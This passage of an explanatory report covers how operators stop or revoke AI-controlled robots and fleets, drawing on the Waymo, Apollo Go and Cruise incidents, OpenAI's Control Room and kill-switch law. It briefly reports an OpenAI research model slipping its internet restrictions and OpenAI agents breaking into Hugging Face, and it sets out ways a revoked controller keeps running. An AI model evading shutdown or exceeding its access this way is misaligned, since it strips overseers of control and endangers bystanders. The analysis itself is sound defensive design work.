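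A short lease removes part of the reason for storing the model on the robot. Hospitals do this partly so that the robot keeps working where the network doesn't reach, but a robot with a 2-second lease stops soon after it loses contact. A robot that loses its signal for a 30-second lift ride needs a lease longer than 30 seconds to keep working. A 60-second lease would be enough, but it would let a robot travel 90.9 metres at full speed after its permission was revoked.

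The hospital can reduce that distance by attaching a speed limit to the longer lease. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot would cover about 18 metres in 60 seconds, including braking. The gate could hold a 2-second lease for normal speed and a 60-second lease for slow driving, and switch to the 60-second lease when the first expires. The hospital could also install a small transmitter in the lift to renew leases locally. The transmitter would need its own way to receive revocations, or it would keep renewing permission the hospital had withdrawn.

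Each gate protects only its own robot. If someone copies the model to a second robot, that robot's gate has to refuse the copy too, which it will do if the hospital has granted no lease for that robot. A robot whose drives accept commands from any program has no gate, so the hospital has no permission to revoke and someone has to stop the robot directly.

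## When a stop or a lost connection causes harm

Suppose the server that renews the hospital robots' leases crashes. Within 2 seconds all twenty leases run out, and the safety gates stop the robots as designed. One robot blocks the doorway of an operating theatre, one stops in the lift, and one blocks the corridor in front of a bed that porters are wheeling to intensive care.

A fail-closed gate blocks a robot's actions when the server doesn't respond. A fail-open gate lets the robot continue under its last permission until the server comes back, so anyone who can cut the connection can keep a revoked robot running. Designers have to decide whether wrongly stopping the robot or wrongly letting it continue would do less damage, which depends on where the robot is and what it is doing.

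In *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, Sharma (2026) proposes an untested design for AI agents in hospitals and other regulated workplaces. A protected program confirms the current rules with a central authority once per period, which is 60 seconds in the hospital example. If it can't reach the authority for longer than one period, it blocks every action. Sharma considers a halted agent strictly preferable to one that acts on outdated rules. That is reasonable for software that recommends drug doses, Sharma's main example, because a doctor can still work out the dose. But the same rule would prevent a robot stopped in a doorway from moving out of the way.

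### A thousand stops, spread out or all at once

Take a fleet of 1,000 robots. Each stops by mistake once a year, perhaps because of a dirty scanner, and stands still for 10 minutes. If the faults are independent, the average number of robots standing still at any moment is

1,000 × 10 ÷ 525,600 = 0.019

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The Poisson distribution, which gives the chance that independent events coincide, then shows how rarely the stops overlap. Two or more robots stand still together for about an hour and a half a year in total, and three or more for about 36 seconds.

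Now suppose the robots themselves never stop by mistake, but the authorization server they share fails once a year for 10 minutes.

| | Separate faults | One server failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stops a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Working time lost a year | 167 robot-hours | 167 robot-hours |
| Robots stopped at the same moment | Almost never more than two | 1,000 |
| Work if a technician has to restart each robot, at 15 minutes a visit | 41 minutes a day | 250 hours, all at once |

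Both columns have the same average downtime, so a buyer who compares only that figure will miss the difference. Five technicians would need 50 hours to restart the fleet after the server failure.

A monitoring program that can halt the whole fleet can make false alarms much more disruptive. If it stops all 1,000 robots whenever one of them raises an alarm, the 1,000 false alarms a year become 1,000 fleet stops, nearly three a day. If it waits for three alarms within ten minutes, unrelated faults will trigger a fleet stop only about once in five or six years, but a real fault in the shared AI model will have to show up in three robots before the other 997 stop.

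These figures assume that the robots' faults are independent. But a power cut, a flood or a snowstorm can disrupt hundreds of robots in the same minute, even if none of the fleet's own equipment has failed.

### San Francisco: a queue for human answers

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

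Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for human confirmation, not to a lost connection. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a person before it goes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that this person does not drive the car but sends advice on the safest action. The car then normally proceeds, but the blackout produced so many requests at once that cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

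In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, which is more consistent with cars waiting in a queue than with cars breaking down. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 p.m., so the average was about two long stops per car. Some reports mistakenly described the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

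Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose all 70 are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 140 requests a minute. Few cars wait long at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait just over two minutes, long enough to count as a stop in the filing. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but any queue grows when requests arrive faster than they can be answered, even if the load is only 7 percent above capacity, as it is here. A hospital gate that refers doubtful actions to a nurse can be overloaded in the same way, since whatever confuses one robot may confuse all twenty.

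SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that at least three of the stopped Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the blackout. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked the road for firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve stranded cars at least 63 times. A dispatcher at the city's emergency call centre spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A state law now requires the hotline to be answered within 30 seconds.

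Halting every car would have made things worse, because the cars already blocking junctions would have stayed there. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car in front of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). About ten minutes later Waymo stopped taking passengers. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. Waymo told city supervisors that it had not paused earlier because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

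Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should shorten the queue by removing some of the human checks. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake (both quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). An earthquake could take out the mobile network along with the traffic lights, and then extra remote operators would not help.

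### Wuhan: probably a lost connection

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service Apollo Go stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan, China. Traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., and a preliminary investigation pointed to a system failure (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). A police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so the confirmed stops involved roughly a tenth of its fleet there.

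The term "system failure" does not identify the cause. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the reason. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also considered flaws in the algorithms a possible cause. ifeng Tech's July commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as fact but cites no official finding. A lost connection is therefore the best explanation so far, but it has not been confirmed.

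If it is right, the cars failed closed in traffic. Videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended some of them, although police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but passengers on fast roads hesitated to get out. One of them, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, and that his car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. That car could evidently still drive. It had stopped in a traffic lane because of how its software responded to a failure elsewhere. Zhu argues that cars in this position should pull over to the roadside.

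China's draft mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars, completed in June 2026, reflects the same view. When communication is unstable or remote help fails, the car must respond reasonably using its own systems and may not leave the problem to a remote operator.

### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Pulling over can also do harm. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move out of traffic. The car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging the woman underneath and making her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash.

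The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a safe state. Many collisions call for that, and Lu would have been better off with it in Wuhan. In this case it was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software was wrong about that.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. The DMV declared the vehicles unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The suspension covered every driverless Cruise car in the state, although only one had hit the woman. The others ran the same software, so halting only that car would have left the danger in place. Cruise never recovered and eventually shut down.

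A regulator can also withdraw part of a permission. In November 2026 the same department barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). The order covered the whole fleet, but only on freeways. Waymo then restricted its freeway operations across the US, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). A partial ban strands fewer passengers, provided the regulator has correctly identified where the danger lies.

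### Who can stop a fleet

A person or program that can stop a fleet can also stop it for a bad reason, and the robots would still stop because the command would be valid. A thief might use stolen credentials to demand a ransom, an employee might act on a grudge, and a supplier might threaten to switch off a hospital's robots during a dispute over an invoice.

An attacker may not need credentials to stop fail-closed robots. Sharma acknowledges that anyone who keeps the central authority out of reach can keep every agent in the affected area halted. The design's emergency channel, which delivers urgent rule changes without waiting for the next period, can also be attacked. An attacker could send false emergency messages to keep agents busy rechecking their rules, or block a real message so that the old rules stay in force. Sharma therefore requires a signature on each emergency message and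 lets an agent accept at most one per half period. With 60-second periods, a second genuine emergency message could have to wait up to 30 seconds.

Chepuri and Srivastava warn that an attacker could also keep a robot standing still with repeated false warnings, such as a notice about a spill. Their signed missions don't prevent this, and their proofs don't cover network flooding, power failure or physical obstruction. A robot that ignored every unsigned warning would be harder to fool, but it would also ignore a visitor shouting that a child had fallen behind it.

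The hospital can limit who may use each stop according to how many robots it halts. Anyone may press the red button, which halts one robot, but only a few named people may halt all twenty. San Francisco's emergency agencies have asked for a power between these two. They want Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" notices automatically, but the company would not commit to this at the March 2026 hearing. Such notices could have kept cars away from the fires, but an intruder in the notice system could also close half the city to the cars. Each notice should therefore cover a limited area and expire automatically.

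### Fallbacks chosen by situation

The events in Wuhan and the Cruise crash together show that no single fallback works in every situation. The hospital robot could choose among several fallbacks when its lease ends.

| Situation | Fallback | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has just touched a person or an unknown object | Stand still | It may pin someone until staff arrive |
| Wide corridor | Brake and stand still | People have to walk around it |
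| Doorway or fire door | Roll clear slowly, then stop | It moves without current permission |
| Lift | Leave when the doors next open, then stop | The landing may be crowded |
| Gripper above a patient | Hold still with the motors powered | The battery may run out |

The robot should check the rows from top to bottom and follow the first that applies, so that contact always takes priority over a blocked door. A humanoid needs more rows because it may fall if it loses power. Each row adds software to test and depends on a sensor reading that may be wrong, as it was in the Cruise car. When the robot can't tell which situation it is in, standing still is usually the better choice indoors, where people move slowly and can walk around it, but it may not be on a motorway.

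Rolling clear of a doorway conflicts with the principle that a robot without a lease must not move. Designers can resolve this by permitting a small set of actions without a lease, such as braking, sounding a warning, lowering a load and driving up to 5 metres at 0.3 metres per second to clear an exit. A short program on the robot has to carry out these actions, because an AI controller that could start them would have a way around revocation. The 5-metre allowance should reset only when the robot receives a new lease. Otherwise, a revoked robot whose connection dropped every minute could move 5 metres each time. Even with these limits, the robot may move another 5 metres after a nurse revokes its mission.

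People nearby also need a way to move a stopped robot. Firefighters in San Francisco can ask Waymo to move a car remotely, but they can't always get through, and sometimes the remote operator can't move it either. A brake release on the hospital robot would let a porter push it out of the doorway in seconds. It would also make the robot easier to steal, but that risk is minor compared with a blocked operating theatre.

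### Several authorities and more than one person

Sharma recommends redundant routes to the authority and a backup in another location, which reduce the risk of a forced halt but don't eliminate it. A hospital could also run three separate authorities. The number of authorities that must agree to renew a lease would then determine how often the fleet stops by mistake and how easily someone can misuse it. The table is based on the assumption that each authority is unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others.

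| Rule for renewing a lease | Time per year when no robot can renew | Compromised authorities that could keep revoked robots running | Compromised authorities that could stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 0.03 seconds | 1 | 3 |
| Any two of three | 1.6 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 26 hours | 3 | 1 |

Requiring two out of three authorities is the best trade-off here, since one compromised authority can neither stop the robots nor keep them running. It makes revocation slightly slower, because the order must reach two authorities before the leases lapse. The figures also depend heavily on the authorities failing independently, as with the two channels of a safety controller. If a tenth of each authority's downtime comes from a cause that hits all three, such as a failure of the hospital's own network, the fleet loses about 53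 minutes a year to that cause alone, far more than the 1.6 minutes in the table.

In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, a dangerous action also requires a minimum number of supervisors' keys, so an attacker with fewer keys can't forge their approval. Each approval covers one action in one situation and carries an expiry time and a counter, so nobody can reuse it later.

Requiring two people for a fleet stop would make misuse harder, but it would also delay the stop when the danger is real. If the second person takes three minutes to answer the phone, each hospital robot can travel another 270 metres. An alternative is to let one person stop all twenty robots for ten minutes and require a second person to extend the stop. A false stop would then end within ten minutes, as long as the same person can't order another.

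### Restarting in stages

After a shared failure, the robots should not all restart at once. Suppose the server needs 50 milliseconds to check a robot's identity and mission before it grants a new lease. It can check 20 robots a second, so if 1,000 send requests at once, the last waits 50 seconds. If each robot times out after 2 seconds and retries, the server spends much of its time on expired requests and may fail again. If each robot waits for a random time of up to two minutes before sending its request, about eight requests arrive per second and the server can keep up.

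Restarting in stages also limits the damage if the fault is still there. Waymo resumed service the day after the blackout, except in areas that still had no power. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan. In August, about four months after the stoppage, ifeng Tech's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could book cars again in three districts.

How long each stage should last depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a remaining fault causes one collision per 100 hours of a robot's work. If all 1,000 robots restart together, they will average ten collisions an hour, with the first after about six minutes. If ten robots restart first, they will average one collision every ten hours. But they have to work for 30 hours to have a 95 percent chance of at least one collision, and the other 990 stand idle meanwhile. A hospital that relies on robots for its supplies needs enough porters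 to cover those hours.

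## How the mechanisms compare with halting one body

The right measure depends on whether the fault lies in one robot's body, in an instruction or in the controller that all the robots share. If one of a hospital's twenty robots has a loose wheel, stopping all of them needlessly takes nineteen sound machines out of service. A faulty AI controller makes all twenty dangerous, so stopping only one leaves the other nineteen at work.

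### Five measures side by side

A person can halt one body by any route that reaches it, such as the red button on its side or a stop command from a browser. The table lists the independent safety controller separately because its scanner can also trigger a stop when nobody is watching. The times in the table are typical for the hospital robot, except for the 35-second figure, which OpenAI gives for a system that stops AI models in its own research.

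| Measure | What it removes | How soon the robot starts to brake | Robots covered | Works without a network | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting one body | That robot's movement | 0.1 s with a button on the robot, 1 to 1.6 s from a browser | One | Button yes, browser no | A reset |
| Independent safety controller | Motor torque, when a button or sensor triggers it | 0.1 s | One | Yes | A reset, or the scanner's field clearing |
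| Persistent gate | Commands that break its rules | At the next command, 0.02 s later, or 2 s and more if a model has to judge a plan | One per gate | Yes, if its rules and data are on the robot | An authorized person |
| Revocation | The controller's permission to command | 0.2 s by notice, up to 2 s by lease | One, several or all | Lease yes, notice no | A new grant |
| Stopping the model at its server | New output from the model | Up to 35 s, plus the commands still in the queue | All that the server drives | No | A restart, or another copy of the model |

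The scanner and the gate act without a person. The times for the other mechanisms start only once someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, and noticing and deciding can take much longer than the stop itself.

How a measure can be undone matters as much as how fast it acts. A porter can reset the red button without knowing why the nurse pressed it. A revocation lasts until a new grant is issued, but if the hospital's task software signs deliveries automatically, it may issue a new mission for the same tablets within seconds, so the nurse also has to cancel the delivery in that software. A persistent gate's block is harder to undo by accident, but a mistaken block also stays until an authorized person clears it, and at night that person may be at home.

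### Stopping the model at its server

OpenAI announced its system, Control Room, in November 2026. It covers research jobs in which models run experiments, take tests or process data, and OpenAI did not build it for robots. But a robot whose model runs on a server gets its movements in much the same way as a research program gets its text, by sending requests to the computers that run the model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes the steps:

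1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's program gets an ID from Control Room.
2. The program sends this ID with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and only then produces output.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then refuses its requests.

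According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that lets the engines handle many requests. A terminated job can briefly keep getting output because of an old answer in the cache. The company is working to reduce the delay to zero.

At its top speed, the hospital robot covers 52.5 metres in 35 seconds. It may then keep executing its last chunk of commands for up to a second, and it needs another 0.90 metres to stop, for a total of about 55 metres. Twenty robots together would cover more than a kilometre. Protecting someone 3 metres in front of a robot still requires the button or the scanner.

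The 35 seconds also begin at the instruction to stop, not when a monitor detects a problem, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models reached an external chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Control Room shortens the shutdown once someone orders it, but does not reduce the time a reviewer takes to decide.

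The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system and how many stops followed a false alarm.

Even so, a robot operator could copy parts of the design. OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because there are many research programs and they change often, while the engines are few and uniform. The same reasoning favours checking a robot's permission at the motors rather than in the AI controller's software. An operator could also choose how many robots share a job ID. If all twenty hospital robots shared one, a single order would cut off the whole fleet. If each robot had its own, the hospital could cut off one or all of them.

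The program that started a job may keep running after Control Room has terminated the job, although it gets no more output from the model. In the hospital, the equivalent is the fleet software, which would still hold the day's deliveries and might send them to another supplier's model. Control Room also fails closed, so if it goes down, the engines reject every request. A laboratory would lose some computing time, but a fleet of robots would all stop at once, blocking lifts and doorways.

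Most hospitals would rent a model, not run their own. Control Room would not help them, since it covers only OpenAI's research. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate tools for taking down models it serves to customers. A customer can always cut its own link to the model, for example by cancelling the key its robots use to send requests. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organizations that build or run AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. One recommendation is an emergency shutdown that lets the organization quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The advice is not binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

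Cutting the link on the hospital's own network could take effect almost at once. The robots would finish their queued commands and brake after at most 2.4 metres. But some robots carry a smaller model for places without a signal. If such a robot's software treats the cut link as an ordinary network failure, it starts the onboard model and the robot keeps driving.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI agents, where a program may be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu's solution is to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over first. For the hospital, this means switching off the onboard model before cutting the link, or making that model subject to the same lease. When someone is in immediate danger, there is no time for this sequence, and staff should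 stop the robots first.

### Five cases

The table shows how each measure performs in five situations. A halt on the body alone is enough for the faulty arm, and for the robot without a network if someone is close enough to press its button.

| Case | Halting one body | Independent safety controller | Persistent gate | Revocation | Stopping the model at its server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arm with a faulty sensor | Enough until the repair | Helps if it uses other sensors | Unreliable if it uses the faulty sensor | Doesn't fix the arm | Stops sound robots too |
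| One robot following a false instruction | A pause | Acts only if someone is in the way | Enough if its rules cover the action | Enough once staff also remove the instruction | Stops sound robots too |
| A faulty controller driving twenty robots | Stops one | Prevents some collisions | Limits the harm | Enough to stop all twenty | Works, but slowly |
| The same controller in a new body | No effect | Works if the new body has one | Works if it fits the new body | Enough if the new body checks permission | Fails if a copy runs elsewhere |
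| A robot without a network | Works with a button on the robot | Works | Works | Works only as a lease | No effect on an onboard model |

Suppose the pharmacy's robot arm is 1 metre long and has a worn shoulder sensor that is wrong by 5 degrees. The gripper is then about 9 centimetres from where the AI controller calculates it to be. A technician can halt the arm and keep it switched off until someone replaces the sensor. A gate that calculates the arm's position from the same sensor can approve a movement that hits a pharmacist. Revoking the AI controller's permission does not solve the problem either, because a human who takes over the arm will be working with the same wrong reading.

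False instructions are harder to deal with because they can outlast the halt. Someone might stick a note on a door saying that robots should leave controlled drugs in an empty office. The red button stops a robot on its way there, but the note remains on the door and its text may still be in the AI controller's memory, so the robot can set off again after the reset. A gate that compares each action with a narrow signed mission would have refused the new destination. Without such a gate, a nurse has to halt the robot, revoke its mission, remove the note and find out which other robots have passed that door.

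In the case of a faulty controller, suppose an overnight update makes the AI controller treat wheelchairs as empty floor. A nurse standing beside one robot can press its stop button within 10 seconds. If one technician then needs a minute to find and stop each of the other 19, the last robot runs for another 19 minutes, and the fleet runs for a total of 193 robot-minutes under the faulty controller. If a nurse instead takes 30 seconds to reach the ward's computer and revokes every lease, all twenty robots begin to brake within 32 seconds, after a total of less than 11 robot-minutes.

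| Robots with the faulty controller | Total running time with buttons | Total running time with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 2 | 80 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 20 | 193 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

With these times, the button is faster for stopping one robot, and revocation is faster for two or more. More staff would narrow the gap, but they would have to know that the fault affects the whole fleet. The safety controllers still help during the 32 seconds, because their scanners can detect a wheelchair regardless of the AI model's output. After the revocation, the hospital should also take the faulty model off the server or restore the previous version. Otherwise the fleet software may grant the same model new leases.

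A controller can also return in another body. Suppose a hospital technician halts robot 7 because it keeps driving at people. The fleet software sees that robot 7 is idle and connects the same AI controller to a spare robot that arrived that morning. Neither the halt nor a revocation that names only robot 7 affects the spare. The hospital has to withdraw the controller's permission for every body, and the spare has to refuse any controller without a valid lease. A list of banned controllers would be weaker than a list of permitted ones, because a retrained copy may not match the banned entry. Stopping the model at the server works only if the spare depends on that server. If the spare has no gate, or has one copied from a lighter robot, staff should leave it switched off.

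In the last case, a robot with its own copy of the model loses its connection in the basement. A revocation notice, a browser stop and a server shutdown then all fail, and only the robot's lease, the button and the scanner can still stop it. If the lease is long so that the robot can use lifts, only the button and the scanner can stop it quickly. A robot whose model runs on the server is less dangerous in this case because it soon runs out of commands.

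### What the law requires

Rules for machines deal with stopping a robot, while most rules for AI models deal with shutting down a model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act can apply to both.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including robots | An emergency stop on most machines, plus limits on machines that learn | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
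| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | A way for a person to halt the system in a safe state | In force, but with a later and changing start date for this duty |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The largest commercial AI models | The ability to restrict, slow or shut down a model | A bill |
| California's September 2026 order | State agencies | A report on whether a mandatory shutdown is feasible | Report published, no shutdown duty |

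The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that latches, as does the older directive it replaces. The new regulation adds that a control system whose behaviour evolves must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. A gate on motion is an obvious way to meet that duty, although the regulation does not prescribe one. The regulation also provides for a supervisor who can stop an autonomous mobile machine from a distance, in addition to the emergency stop.

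Article 14, as quoted in Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objects that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle who may stop the system, when, and what counts as a safe state. A shared controller adds another difficulty, because the red button may be enough if "the system" is one robot, but not if it is the AI controller that drives all twenty.

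Article 14 also doesn't cover every robot. A robot's AI counts as high-risk mainly when it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification. The duty might therefore apply to a model that detects people in the robot's path but not to one that plans deliveries. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers can't rely on the original dates.

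The American bill concerns AI models, not robots. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Few robot makers would meet these thresholds, although the companies that supply their models might.

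Such a company would have to be able to refuse new requests, block users, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual capabilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use these powers after certain incidents, including an AI sabotaging a shutdown order and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would start with milder measures where they are enough. The company would carry out the order itself, so the government would have no switch of its own. Fines for violating an emergency order could reach $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

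None of these powers acts on a motor, so a company could comply in full while a robot with its own copy of the model kept driving. An injury to one patient by one robot would also fall far below the damage threshold, though other triggers might apply, such as an AI ignoring instructions in a high-stakes setting. According to Perez, Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI by early October.

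On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory AI "kill switch" is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order does not impose a kill switch, although many headlines linked it to one.

The resulting report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the recommendations are not binding and that the state has no such power today. Developers of large AI systems would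 also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can turn these ideas into bills when they return on 7 December.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A hospital that wants leases, persistent refusals or a staged restart will therefore have to write them into its contract with the robot's supplier.

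### The dispute over wider controls

Supporters of local stops can cite calculated failure rates, such as those for Doosan Robotics' arms, but nobody can calculate such a rate for programming mistakes in the software that grants leases to a fleet.

A local stop also works before anyone understands the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. A stop at the model's server would have required identifying the model first. Similarly, a nurse can press the red button without knowing which AI controller is driving the robot.

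But a button needs someone to press it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the simple, marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. A scanner or a gate doesn't depend on bystanders, but it reacts only to the dangers its designers chose.

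Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means were mostly missing in cases of physical harm, while legal or institutional authority was mostly missing in cases of economic and informational harm. This supports investing in stops for robots before arguing over who may order them. The data don't show how often stops succeed, because cases where a stop prevented all harm are seldom reported as incidents of harm.

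Critics of wider controls worry that they would also shut down unrelated systems. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. A hospital in the US or abroad whose robots planned their work with either model would have lost that model for nearly three weeks because of a dispute that had nothing to do with robots. The American bill and the Californian proposals both call for proportionate measures, but a company can apply a narrow measure only if its systems can separate one group of users from another. Lu makes the related point that if nobody has recorded which tasks belong to which agent, a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated work.

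Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use a mandated switch fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He also told Reason that companies might do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". The doubt about speed is even stronger for robots, which can hit someone within a second. The worry about minimum standards is less convincing here, because machine makers have had to fit emergency stops for decades and many also sell scanners, speed limits and better brakes.

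The case for wider controls depends mostly on how many bodies a controller can reach. If a single caged arm has its own computer and can't operate anything else, a revocation system would add software and a new way to fail, but would prevent little that the stop button doesn't. In the wheelchair example, with twenty robots under one controller, revocation cut the running time by a factor of 18. Only revocation or a server stop deals with the shared fault at its source. But if the authorization server fails, the whole fleet can halt.

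A hospital can limit that risk by keeping the wider controls separate from the stop circuit. A mistake in the lease software could still strand the robots or leave a revoked one running, but the red button would work in either case.
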